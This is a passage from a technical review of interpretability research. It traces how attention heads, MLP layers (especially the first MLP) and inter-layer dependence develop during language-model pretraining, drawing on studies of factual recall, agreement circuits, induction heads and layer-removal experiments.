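General heads dominated early on and mostly kept their role. Specialised heads became more common later but changed often. When a fact-answer head lost its role, it usually became inactive or started to serve a whole relation. The fact-answer heads in the final model had an overlap of only 0.2 with those at the previous checkpoint, where 1 means identical sets. But the two checkpoints were about 1.9 trillion tokens apart, so the low overlap doesn't mean that these heads were still changing rapidly at the end of training.

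The FFNs looked much steadier. All 32 contributed to the answers, and most were general from the start. Between about 146 billion and 167 billion tokens, when the model's accuracy passed 80%, many switched to relation-answer roles, but most soon went back to being general. For the harder facts, a few FFNs gradually became fact-answer components and then returned to the general role.

Hakimi and colleagues suggest that FFNs may provide a stable base for the more changeable attention heads, but they also give good reasons to doubt this. An FFN had to be active on 90% of the relevant tokens to qualify for a role, compared with 10% for a head, and the choice of threshold can affect how general the FFNs appear. An FFN also contains thousands of neurons. If different neurons respond to different facts, the layer will seem general even though its neurons are specialised.

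The model learned facts about places, languages and sports earlier than the names of authors, directors and chief executives. Its top prediction was right for 80% of the first group after about 104 billion tokens and for 80% of the second after 293 billion. By then, the right name was usually among the top ten predictions, so the remaining difficulty was choosing between plausible candidates. Hakimi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data containing more prominent people than places. The second group contained only 47 facts, so a few answers could noticeably change its accuracy.

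These totals don't separate the first FFN from the other 31. The checkpoints also start too late to show how the first FFN's role begins. By 20 billion tokens, OLMo-7B had seen more than twice as much text as Pythia 1B had when Pythia's bigram subnetwork was most accurate. Repeating the athlete study on the early checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B could show whether the first MLP's token-level output becomes useful for recall before the MLPs in blocks 2 to 6 learn the facts.

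The role of MLPs looks less stable at the level of individual neurons. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They followed the dense model over about 2.5 trillion training tokens and the mixture-of-experts model over about 5 trillion. At each checkpoint, they divided the increase in the right answer's log-probability among individual neurons.

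In the mixture-of-experts model, the top 1% of neurons accounted for over 45% of the positive contributions, and the pattern of important neurons settled within 100,000 steps, or about 8% of training. The dense model had no such core group of neurons, and the importance of its neurons kept changing throughout training. This is compatible with the steady FFNs in OLMo-7B, because a layer can keep contributing to every answer even as the neurons responsible for its contribution change.

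Attention showed a similar contrast. Masking the ten most important heads reduced how often the top ten predictions included the right answer by over 50% in the dense model, but by less than 10% in the mixture-of-experts model. The architecture can therefore affect how widely a model spreads its factual processing and how early that distribution becomes stable. Even if the first MLP has a stable role in one model, different neurons may perform it at different points in training, and a model with a different kind of MLP may develop it differently.

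## The first MLP in agreement and induction circuits during training

The factual-recall studies that followed models through training did not separate the first MLP from the other MLPs. Subject-verb agreement is a simpler behaviour to follow than factual recall. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced it through the checkpoints of Pythia 1B and of ten Pythia 410M runs with different random seeds.

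After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A bigram model can't do this reliably, because it predicts the verb from "cabinet" alone. A Transformer has to detect that "keys" is plural, carry this information to the position of "cabinet", which only attention can do, and raise the score of the right verb form when it predicts the next word there.

The test sentences use 16 nouns for people, as in "The guard near the doctors". The sentences come in pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. A model gets a pair right only if it gives the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one in both sentences. The agreement gap, G, is the average logarithm of the ratio of the correct verb's probability to the wrong verb's. In the final Pythia 1B, G is 3.48, so the correct verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the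 wrong one.

Yao and colleagues score a component, or a set of components, in two ways:

necessity = (G − G_mean) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_other)

G_mean is the gap after mean ablation. G_swap is the gap after replacing the component's activations with those from the other sentence in the pair. G_other is the gap when the model reads the other sentence, and it is negative because the model then prefers the other verb. Suppose a swap moves the gap from 3.48 to −2.29, and reading the other sentence would move it to −3.48. The sufficiency is then 5.77 / 6.96, or 83%. Activation patching tests this weaker kind of sufficiency.

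### An early behaviour with a shrinking circuit

Up to step 512, every model preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and all got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through training, Pythia 1B got 99.0% right. It therefore learned agreement before its bigram subnetwork reached its best fit, near step 4,000. Its accuracy fell slightly to 94.8% by the last checkpoint, with errors on sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject.

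To find the MLP neurons responsible, Yao and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation at the subject by the gradient of the agreement gap with respect to that activation. They computed the gradient on a version of the model with its nonlinear functions frozen into linear ones. The method follows Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons almost fully control agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Yao and colleagues then estimated how many of the top-ranked neurons are needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency.

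They also scored every attention head at the position where the model predicts the verb. For each of the three main heads in Pythia 1B, the table shows the lower of its necessity and sufficiency scores. The first number in a head's name is its block.

| Step | Neurons needed at the subject | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
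| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Even the early circuit is a small part of the model's 131,072 MLP neurons. Most of the shrinking happens while accuracy is already high, and the later neurons mostly come from the earlier set. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still among the 31 at the end. The bigram subnetwork in the same model instead spread to more layers late in training. The shrinking depends somewhat on the threshold. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, the number of neurons rises again at the last checkpoint.

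In eight of the ten Pythia 410M runs, the number of neurons needed for agreement fell in the same way, from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. The other two runs had sudden jumps in training loss. One of them could still handle agreement at the end, but with 30 neurons, none of which were among the 12 needed at step 50,000. A disturbance in training can therefore replace the neurons behind a behaviour without changing the behaviour much. The leading attention head changed between step 2,000 and the end in six of the ten runs.

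### Where the neurons lie

For the earlier checkpoints, Yao and colleagues show the neurons' layers only in diagrams, without counts per block. For the final Pythia 1B, they built a smaller circuit, partly by hand, and list its 18 neurons. None of them is in the first MLP (block 0). Ten are at the subject, with one each in blocks 1, 5, 8 and 12, and two each in blocks 9, 10 and 11. Head 13.7 carries the information to the prediction position, where four neurons in block 14 and four in block 15 affect the choice of verb.

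The model's architecture limits where the neurons could have been earlier in training. A head in block 15 can read what any MLP from block 0 to block 14 has written at the subject, while head 13.7 can read only from blocks 0 to 12. After the change of head, head 13.7 therefore can't read any subject neurons in blocks 13 and 14.

It also allows a new stage of processing. Block 15 is the last block, and Pythia runs the attention and MLP layers of each block in parallel, so no MLP can process the output of head 15.7. The MLPs in blocks 14 and 15 can both process the output of head 13.7. Consistent with this, the highest neuron score at the prediction position rose from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end of training, compared with a rise from 0.05 to 0.40 at the subject.

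The 18 neurons and one head have a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. They work about as well on sentences with relative clauses and on examples from Wikipedia. Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", lowers the sufficiency to 42%. Yao and colleagues present the circuit as one route for the information and only part of what the model does for agreement.

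### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had already found that a circuit's parts can change while its algorithm stays the same. They studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks, including agreement. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 began copying names into the prediction after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Head 5.9 had helped continue sequences, such as "Thursday" with "Friday", but lost this role near the end of training, as head 11.0 became better at it. The model's performance hardly changed during these shifts.

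To check the algorithm, they divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps and measured, at each checkpoint, how much of each step's effect came from the expected types of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the prediction. They did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles.

Tigges and colleagues ran this test only on the indirect-object task, so it doesn't establish that the agreement algorithm is stable. At a coarse level, agreement in Pythia 1B looks stable, since attention carries number from the subject to the verb throughout training. But in the late model, MLP neurons also process the signal after the main head delivers it, which wasn't possible with the early model's main head. Whether the early and late models use the same algorithm depends on how detailed a description of the algorithm is used.

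*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a similar change in another task. The number of components needed to recover 80% of the behaviour fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at step 143,000, and three heads in the same layer were important in succession. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two heads improved the result.

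*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how consistently the same components appear in OLMo 2 1B's circuits for different examples of one task. This consistency was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and then declined. The model was still close to guessing on several of the tasks that early in training, so the early figures may not describe working circuits. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that circuits always become more uniform with training.

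Tigges and colleagues use the first MLP in their measurements. Their score for copying names starts from the residual stream just after the first MLP, and their score for continuing sequences uses the effective embedding, MLP₀(W_E), that McDougall and colleagues had used for GPT-2. Both scores assume that later heads read tokens in the form the first MLP gives them, so a change in that form could look like a change in a head. But such a change would probably affect several heads at once, so when one head's score falls as another's rises, the heads themselves are more likely to have changed.

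### The first MLP outside the agreement circuit

Yao and colleagues excluded the first MLP at the subject from their final circuit because ablating it did too much general damage. When they replaced its output there with the average over the subjects in their test sentences, the loss on the correct verb rose from 4.05 to 4.86, or about 0.82 nats (the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms). This more than halves the verb's typical probability. Doing the same to the MLP in block 5 changed the loss by only −0.01. The results on Wikipedia sentences were almost identical, at +0.83 and −0.01.

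They suggest that the first MLP may construct the information about number, which the circuit then only moves. This is plausible. The two sentences in a pair are identical up to the subject, so any difference at the subject's position must come from the subject token. Yao and colleagues also averaged out what the attention heads at that position read from their own position, and the agreement gap fell only from 3.48 to 3.43. The information must therefore travel mainly through the embedding and the MLPs. It is already easy to read in block 1, where one of the circuit's neurons has an average activation of 1.80 for plural nouns, −0.12 for singular nouns and −0.10 for other words.

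However, the embedding may already mark plurals clearly enough for that neuron, and the 0.82 rise in loss doesn't show what the first MLP adds. If the ablation removed all information about number and nothing else, the model might favour one verb form by three to one regardless of the subject, which would raise the loss by about 0.8. But the loss could rise just as much if the model became less likely to predict any verb. The agreement gap after the ablation would distinguish these explanations, but Yao and colleagues report only the loss. The comparison with block 5 doesn't help much either, because ablating that block's MLP left the loss unchanged even though it contains one of the circuit's neurons.

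Pythia allows a more direct test because its first MLP depends only on the current token. A researcher could give the model the embedding of "key" together with the first MLP's output for "keys". If the model then predicted "are", later layers would have to be getting the subject's number mainly from the MLP's output. If it still predicted "is", they would probably be relying on the embedding.

Leaving out the first MLP also means that "sparse" describes only how the signal is transported. Eighteen neurons are enough to transport most of the signal once it exists, but creating it could take thousands of neurons in the first MLP. The neuron counts at the earlier checkpoints could include neurons in the first MLP, but the scoring method ignored any effect a neuron has through other MLPs. This could understate the first MLP's importance more than any other's, because 15 MLPs follow it. When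 Yao and colleagues included those effects, 42 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 did. The circuit still became sparser during training, which makes that finding more secure than the list of 555 neurons at step 2,000.

### Induction heads and what they need from block 0

Mean ablation keeps the part of the first MLP's output that is the same for every token. This is an advantage in the agreement test, because this constant part carries no information about whether the token is "key" or "keys". The constant part is important, however, in the circuit that lets models repeat earlier text.

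After the text "a b c a b", an induction circuit predicts "c". It needs two attention heads in different blocks. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity, so the position of "c" also carries the information "preceded by b". At the second "b", an induction head attends to the position preceded by "b", which holds "c", and copies "c" into the prediction. This works regardless of what the tokens mean. In most Pythia models, Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens, or around step 1,000, shortly before Pythia 1B mastered agreement.

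Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, came across the constant while studying "pre-pretraining", a short round of training on a small text collection before the main one. Their model had the Llama architecture, with 12 blocks and 127 million parameters. Between the two rounds they threw away the embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the tokenizer, so only the attention layers, MLPs and normalisation could carry anything over. A first round on 100 million words of English still lowered perplexity by 45% after 10 million words of the second round, but by only about 1% after 300 million.

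Most of the early advantage came from an induction circuit. Fittschen and colleagues copied block 0, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into an otherwise random model, and after 30 million words of training the model had 79% of the full gain. Copying only the six heads gave 15%, and copying only block 0 gave 14%, so the heads seem to depend on something that block 0 provides.

To find out what, they changed the two parts of block 0 separately and gave the model random token sequences that repeat once. The attention scores below are the average attention to the position each head should attend to.

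| Change to block 0 | Attention of previous-token head 1.8 | Attention of induction head 5.8 | Loss when copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| First MLP set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| First MLP replaced by its average output | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| Attention set to zero | 1.00 | 0.22 | 11.6 |

Setting the first MLP's output to zero stops both heads from working and raises the loss above that of a uniform guess (about 9.7). Replacing the output instead with the same average vector at every position restores both attention patterns and undoes about 70% of the increase in loss.

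### Why a previous-token head needs a constant

A previous-token head has to choose a position by its distance, whatever token is there. Rotary encoding makes this possible by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on their positions. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that a head can learn this pattern with rotary encoding but not without any position encoding. If the query and key are the same vectors at every position before rotation, the attention score depends only on the distance Δ between them:

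score(Δ) = Σₚ Aₚ cos(θₚΔ − φₚ)

Each p is a pair of dimensions that rotates by an angle θₚ per position. Aₚ is the strength of the match in that pair, and φₚ is a learned offset. When φₚ = θₚ, the cosine is highest at Δ = 1, the previous token. In head 1.8, the preference for the previous token comes mostly from the fastest-rotating pairs, and without them the head's attention to that token drops from 0.99 to 0.08.

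The rotation needs a constant vector to act on. Token embeddings differ, and Llama's attention layers don't add learned constants to queries and keys, so the constant has to come from the residual stream. The queries and keys of the two previous-token heads are 97–98% constant across tokens, and 93–94% of them comes from the constant that the first MLP writes.

The constant carries no information about the text, unlike the output of a token-level transformation, which is useful because it differs from one token to another. A single learned vector could replace the constant, and the MLPs in GPT-2 and Pythia have such a vector, the bias b₂. Llama's MLPs have no biases, so this model has to produce the constant from its neurons.

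It does this in a distributed way. In a gated MLP, a neuron contributes σ(g · x)(u · x)d, where g, u and d are its weights in W_gate, W_up and W_down. The product σ(g · x)(u · x) is positive on average if g and u point in similar directions, because the two factors tend to have the same sign, and negative on average if g and u point in opposite directions. During training, d comes to point partly towards a shared direction in the first group of neurons and partly away from it in the second. Multiplying d by a negative number reverses it, so the second group also pushes towards the shared direction and the contributions add up. Of the 2,688 neurons, 2,080 push the same way, and the rest cancel only 2% of the total.

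The resulting constant is 0.38 times as long as the MLP's typical output. The ratio is 0.19 in an untrained model and ranges from 0.38 to 0.59 in the six models that Fittschen and colleagues trained on natural language or part-of-speech tags, so training strengthens something that random weights already produce. The researchers also built the whole circuit, including the constant, by hand in a random model, using only statistics from the trained one. After training on 30 million words of English, the model with the hand-built circuit had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the model with the full first round and 88.4 for one that started from random weights.

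The same first MLP also transforms the current token's embedding. About half of induction head 5.8's query, which has to identify the current token, comes through this MLP. Replacing the MLP with its average leaves the copying loss 1.6 above the original, even though the attention patterns remain intact. Llama runs attention before the MLP, but three heads in block 0 attend mainly to the current token, and their copy of its embedding makes up 97% of what the first MLP reads. In this model, at least, the first MLP therefore works mostly on the current token.

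These results complicate the distinction between lost information and spoofing. Later heads use the constant that the zeros replace, yet any harm from replacing a constant with zeros counts as spoofing, a term that suggests a side effect of the experiment. Part of the damage from deleting block 0 in larger Llama models could come from previous-token heads that can no longer find the previous token.

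It is unclear how far this extends beyond one small model. *Round and Round We Go!* found a previous-token head in the first attention layer of Gemma 7B, which runs before any MLP, so that head cannot depend on the first MLP. Pythia's attention layers have learned biases for queries and keys, which could supply a constant without the first MLP. Comparing zero and mean ablation of the first MLP at Pythia's checkpoints around step 1,000 would show whether the model's previous-token heads depend on a constant from that MLP when induction first appears.

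## How layers come to depend on one another during pretraining

If a previous-token head in block 1 fails because the first MLP's constant is missing, the damage depends on both the head and the MLP. Ablation attributes all of it to the removed layer. That would be reasonable if layers worked independently, which researchers can test by removing several at once.

Suppose that removing layer A raises the loss by 1 nat, and so does removing layer B. If the two layers are independent, removing both should raise the loss by about 2 nats. If A produces something that only B uses, removing either layer disrupts the same computation, and removing both may still raise the loss by only 1 nat. If each layer can perform the other's function, removing one barely raises the loss, but removing both raises it by much more than the sum of the two separate increases.

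In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) found a mild case of this last pattern in GPT-2 Medium. Removing blocks 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which compound to 18.0%. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3%.

The attention heads in block 0 of Pythia 1B are a stronger case. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* studied how this model closes nested brackets, and attributed the encoding of the current token to the first MLP and all eight heads in block 0. Removing the eight heads together did far more damage than the eight single removals combined, so testing them one by one would make them look unimportant.

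Deleting block 0 alone ruins a finished model, so no other block can take its place. But the size of the damage may depend as much on how later blocks adapted to block 0's output during training as on what block 0 computes.

### What layers compute only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, developed a measure of this dependence and applied it to training checkpoints. Let gⱼ(h) be what block j adds to the residual stream when its input is h. For two blocks, i followed by j, the measure starts from

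U(i, j) = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

This is the change in block j's output when block i runs first. It is zero if block j would add the same vector either way. For blocks 0 and 1, h is the raw embedding, so U compares what block 1 adds after block 0 with what it adds when it receives the embedding directly.

With three blocks, the measure also has to leave out anything that a pair can explain:

U(a, b, c) = g_c(after a and b) − g_c(after a) − g_c(after b) + g_c(after neither)

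If a and b each change block c's output but their effects simply add up, this is zero. The calculation for larger groups follows the same pattern of alternating signs. Kim and Lim divide the length of U by the length of what the last block adds when all the others have run. The result can exceed 1, so it is not a share of that block's output.

The measurements cover groups of two to six adjacent blocks and are averaged over all such groups in a model. The baseline for Pythia is step 0, before any training. OLMo's developers did not release a step 0 checkpoint, so the baseline for OLMo is the earliest available checkpoint, taken after 4 billion tokens.

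| Blocks in group | Pythia 1B, baseline | Pythia 1B, last checkpoint | Growth | OLMo 1B, baseline | OLMo 1B, last checkpoint | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.62× | 0.39 | 0.80 | 2.05× |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 3.24× | 0.19 | 0.74 | 3.87× |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 6.82× | 0.12 | 0.79 | 6.86× |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 13.1× | 0.08 | 0.93 | 11.4× |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.38 | 23.6× | 0.07 | 1.08 | 16.5× |

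The measure grew for every group size in all seven models tested. In Pythia 1.4B, it stayed near its starting level until about step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), roughly when induction heads appear in most Pythia models. OLMo's baseline comes after this point, so its growth figures may be too low. The paper calls the last Pythia checkpoint final, but its list of checkpoints ends at step 64,000, less than halfway through training.

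The growth factor of 23.6 is less dramatic than it looks. In Pythia 1B, the factor roughly doubles with each block added to the group, as it would if each block's influence on later blocks had about doubled and these influences multiplied. Kim and Lim warn against comparing growth factors between groups of different sizes.

Some of the growth may also come from trained blocks responding badly to the unfamiliar inputs that skipping creates. Random blocks have not been trained on any particular kind of input, so this effect would not apply to them.

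To check whether U matters for predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the residual stream just after the group's last block. For pairs of blocks in Pythia 1B, this multiplied perplexity by 14.5, while subtracting a random vector of the same length multiplied it by 2.1. Removing U did more damage than subtracting the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size. But a random vector is a weak control, because most random directions may have little effect on later layers. A fairer control would be to subtract an equally long part of the same block's output that doesn't depend on the other blocks.

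The averages presumably include the first layer, block 0, since they cover every group of adjacent blocks. But it has little weight in them, because it appears in only one of the 15 pairs and one of the 11 groups of six in Pythia 1B. Kim and Lim give no separate figure for block 0, so their results show that blocks in general become more interdependent, but not that the others come to depend on block 0 in particular.

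They also removed groups of blocks, though none of the groups they list includes block 0. In Pythia 1B, blocks 1 and 2 had the weakest interaction of the pairs considered for removal, yet removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1. Removing the pair with the strongest interaction, blocks 13 and 14, raised it only to 90.6. Early blocks can therefore be important for what they do individually, even when they interact little with each other.

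### Larger updates or more sensitive layers

Removing a block can become more harmful during training because the block may add more to the residual stream or because later blocks may become more sensitive to its absence. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, separated these two causes. They skipped one block at a time at several checkpoints, but never the first or last block.

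In six runs of Pythia 160M with different seeds, skipping a block changed the top prediction at 29.0% of positions at step 14,000 and 36.9% at step 143,000. The size of the missing update also grew, from 0.39 to 0.59 of the size of the residual stream. When Tao and colleagues rescaled the missing updates to be equally large at both checkpoints, the effect on the model's predictions fell by about 9% between them. Skipping a block therefore seems to do more damage later in training because the updates are larger, not because later blocks are more sensitive. However, sensitivity did rise for the smallest rescaled updates.

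This matters for Kim and Lim's measure, U, which adjusts for how much the last block adds to the stream but not for how much earlier blocks add. If earlier blocks make larger changes to the stream, U can grow even when the last block hasn't become more sensitive. The two studies cover different parts of training, so Tao and colleagues' result doesn't show how much of U's growth comes from these larger changes.

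Removal does not always become more harmful as training proceeds. In OLMo-2 7B, the share of predictions it changed on general text fell from 14.6% to 13.1%, while the relative size of the updates hardly changed. Across models, blocks roughly kept their order of importance during training, with a median correlation of 0.675 between their early and final rankings.

Garcia also tested whether one block can replace another by copying its weights into the other's place. In GPT-2 Medium, this changed the predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, even in the worse of the two directions. For the remaining pair, blocks 0 and 1, the divergence was 2.60. Garcia then compared copying with swapping two blocks, which keeps both computations but reverses their order. In Pythia 410M and 1.4B, copying became more harmful relative to swapping as training progressed.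 This suggests that blocks develop distinct functions that a neighbour's weights can't reproduce.

### Removing units from layer 0 at three checkpoints

Few experiments have repeated the same ablation within layer 0 at different points in training. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, did so in a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters and unusual MLPs. A quarter of each MLP's parameters belong to "logic units". Each unit computes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, from its input, and outputs A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A but not B"). The rest of the MLP consists of ordinary GELU neurons, as in GPT-2 and Pythia.

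Oskin set the logic units' contributions to zero, first in single layers and then in all of them. As a control, Oskin removed an equal number of randomly chosen GELU neurons from every layer. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats.

| Removed | Step 50,000 | Step 100,000 | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic units in layer 0 | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.23 |
| Logic units in all layers | 3.20 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
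| Random GELU neurons in all layers | 1.11 | 1.62 | 4.63 |

At the final checkpoint, removing the logic units in layer 0 multiplied perplexity by about nine, an increase of 187 points. Removing the units in any one deeper layer added 1 to 6 points. The loss increases from these single-layer removals add up to about 3.5 nats, but removing all the logic units at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats. The deeper layers' units must therefore matter more as a group than their individual removals suggest.

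The damage from removing logic units rose from 3.20 to 5.16 nats, but the damage from removing random GELU neurons, the control, rose even more, from 1.11 to 4.63. Most of the increase therefore seems to reflect the model becoming more sensitive to losing many neurons at once, rather than a growing reliance on logic units. The gap between the two shrank from about 2.1 nats at the first two checkpoints to 0.5 at the last.

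The model came to depend strongly on layer 0 early in training, while the damage from removing units throughout the model kept growing. At step 50,000, after 18% of training, removing layer 0's logic units already raised the loss by 2.08 nats, and this figure rose by only 0.15 nats afterward. The increase in perplexity fell from 220 to 187 points over the same period because the intact model had improved.

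Oskin reports no control that removes GELU neurons from layer 0 alone. At step 50,000, removing GELU neurons from every layer, including layer 0, did about half as much damage as removing only the logic units in layer 0. This suggests that the logic units in layer 0 were more important than the same number of GELU neurons there. By the last checkpoint, removing GELU neurons from every layer did too much damage to support the same inference. The GELU neurons in layer 0 might by then have been just as important as the logic units, which would weaken the evidence that logic units are especially important but not the evidence that layer 0 is.

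The large effect of layer 0 is also spread across many units. Removing any one of the units that Oskin could interpret changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. But removing the direction in layer 0's output that separates function words, such as " the", from content words did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. Many units must therefore contribute to this distinction.

It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary Transformers. Oskin trained only one model of this kind for the ablation, and its logic units behave differently in layer 0, the only layer where B usually carries much information. The logic units' outputs are also never negative, so some of the 2.23 nats may come from zeroing their constant part.

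### When layers settle and align

The early dependence on layer 0 fits an older finding that earlier layers of Pythia models settle sooner than later ones. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, compared each attention and MLP layer's outputs at successive checkpoints with its outputs at the last one, using a similarity score between 0 and 1. Earlier layers settled first at every size they studied, up to 2.8 billion parameters. After 20% of training, the average MLP score was 0.8 in Pythia 2.8B but only around 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models.

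Part of this order follows from the architecture. Pythia's first MLP receives only the token embedding, so its output can settle as soon as the embeddings and its own weights do. A later layer's output can keep changing as long as any earlier layer does. The score ignores rotations, so a layer can count as settled even while all its output directions are still rotating together.

In *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations*, an ICML workshop paper, Bray (2026) followed six models from four families through training. Early on, the main directions along which neighbouring MLPs transform the residual stream became aligned, starting near the output and spreading back towards the input. The first MLP would therefore be among the last to align with its neighbour, even though the outputs of early layers settle first. Both can be true because a layer's outputs can keep a stable pattern while the weights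 around it continue to adjust.

The alignment lasted in Pythia and BLOOM, whose MLPs use GELU, but gradually disappeared in OLMo-2 and TinyLlama, which use SwiGLU, a gated design. Bray attributes the difference to the activation function, but the four model families also differ in other ways, such as their training data. Training two models that differ only in their MLP design would be a much better test of this explanation.

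*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured whether the directions that dominate one block's output match the directions the next block responds to most. The match was close to chance in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at every training stage examined. This agrees with the weak late alignment in SwiGLU models, but the measurement covers whole blocks, so it doesn't directly test Bray's result about MLPs.

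A block can still depend heavily on an earlier one without this alignment of their dominant directions. Amber 7B, one of Kim and Lim's models, uses SwiGLU as part of the Llama architecture, and its joint dependence grew by a factor of 1.71 for pairs and 14.1 for groups of six.

Layers can also affect how other layers learn. In *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, Lee (2026) studied this in more than a thousand five-layer networks trained to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. Lee slightly changed one layer's weights in a copy of a network, trained the copy alongside the original, and measured how far the other layers diverged between the two. Early in training, the other layers responded weakly, and their response had no stable relation to their distance from the changed layer. Later, the layers next to the changed one responded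 most in almost all the networks.

Lee left the first layer out of the analysis, and these networks have no residual stream. In a network with a residual stream, the first MLP could affect learning in distant layers as much as in neighbouring ones.

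## Models trained without early MLPs or with lookup tables beside them

If later blocks adapt to the first MLP during training, deleting it from a finished model shows only how much they depend on it. To find out whether a model needs a first MLP at all, researchers have to train models without one. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) trained dozens of them in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, and many did better than a standard model of the same size.

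### Moving MLPs with the parameter count fixed

Ikeda and colleagues removed the MLPs from some blocks of a Llama architecture and widened the remaining MLPs to keep the total number of parameters the same. In the standard 12-block model, each MLP has 4,480 neurons. With only eight MLPs, each has 6,721, and with only one, it has 53,765.

The remaining MLPs occupied consecutive blocks at the start, middle or end of the model, covering between 10% and 90% of the blocks. With MLPs in the middle 70%, a 12-block model has none in its first two and last two blocks, a 24-block model has none in its first four and last four, and a 40-block model has none in its first six and last six. With MLPs in the last 70%, the first four, eight or twelve blocks have none, respectively.

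The table shows the average change in benchmark scores relative to the standard model, with the sign reversed for perplexity so that a positive number is always an improvement. For the first three models, the paper gives averages only for the five best layouts, so some entries are upper limits. The last four rows come from a second set of runs, in which the learning rate stayed constant until near the end of training and then fell.

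| Model | Training tokens | MLPs in first 70% | MLPs in middle 70% | MLPs in last 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285M, 12 blocks | 5.8 billion | at most +1.37% | +3.78% | +1.94% |
| 570M, 24 blocks | 11 billion | at most +0.12% | +1.81% | +0.12% |
| 570M, 40 blocks | 11 billion | +2.35% | +3.36% | at most +2.15% |
| 1.2B, 40 blocks | 23 billion | +0.69% | +1.29% | +0.52% |
| 285M, 12 blocks (second set) | 8.8 billion | −1.08% | +3.48% | +3.23% |
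| 285M, 12 blocks (second set) | 70.4 billion | −2.59% | +3.18% | +1.65% |
| 1.2B, 40 blocks (second set) | 26 billion | −1.39% | −0.70% | −0.48% |
| 1.2B, 40 blocks (second set) | 104 billion | −2.13% | +0.04% | +0.62% |

In the 12- and 24-block models, none of the five best layouts had a first MLP. The best 12-block layout lacked only the MLPs in blocks 0 and 1 (+4.72%), and the second best lacked only those in blocks 0 and 11 (+4.35%). These two layouts come closest to testing the first MLP directly, and leaving it out did no harm when its parameters went to other blocks. In the 40-block 570M model, however, the best layout kept the first MLP and lacked the last four (+3.41%), just ahead of the middle-70% layout.

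Ikeda and colleagues conclude that the middle 70% is consistently best, but their second set of runs supports this only for the small model. In the 1.2B model, the middle layout lost its advantage over the standard design. After 104 billion tokens, the best layout was the last 70%, which has no MLP in its first 12 blocks. They report no repeat runs with different random seeds, and all the figures in a row depend on the same standard model, so differences of one or two percent may be noise. A safer conclusion is that these models can do without early MLPs at no clear cost. The layout with the first MLP but none in the last 30% of blocks did worst in every run of the second set.

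Concentrating the MLPs in only 10% or 30% of the blocks made nearly all results worse than the standard model's, and perplexity on Wikipedia text was 1.6% to 19.1% higher. A model seems to need MLPs in many of its blocks, but block 0 doesn't need one.

Leaving out early MLPs did not hurt factual recall either. On zsRE, a set of 19,086 factual questions, placing MLPs only in the middle 70% of blocks improved the 24-block model's accuracy by 3.80%, while placing them only in the first 70% lowered it by 0.54%. The middle placement improved the 1.2B model's accuracy by 3.06%. These changes are relative, so the 1.2B model's accuracy rose only from 19.6% to about 20.2%. The result fits the athlete study, in which MLPs after the first did most of the retrieval.

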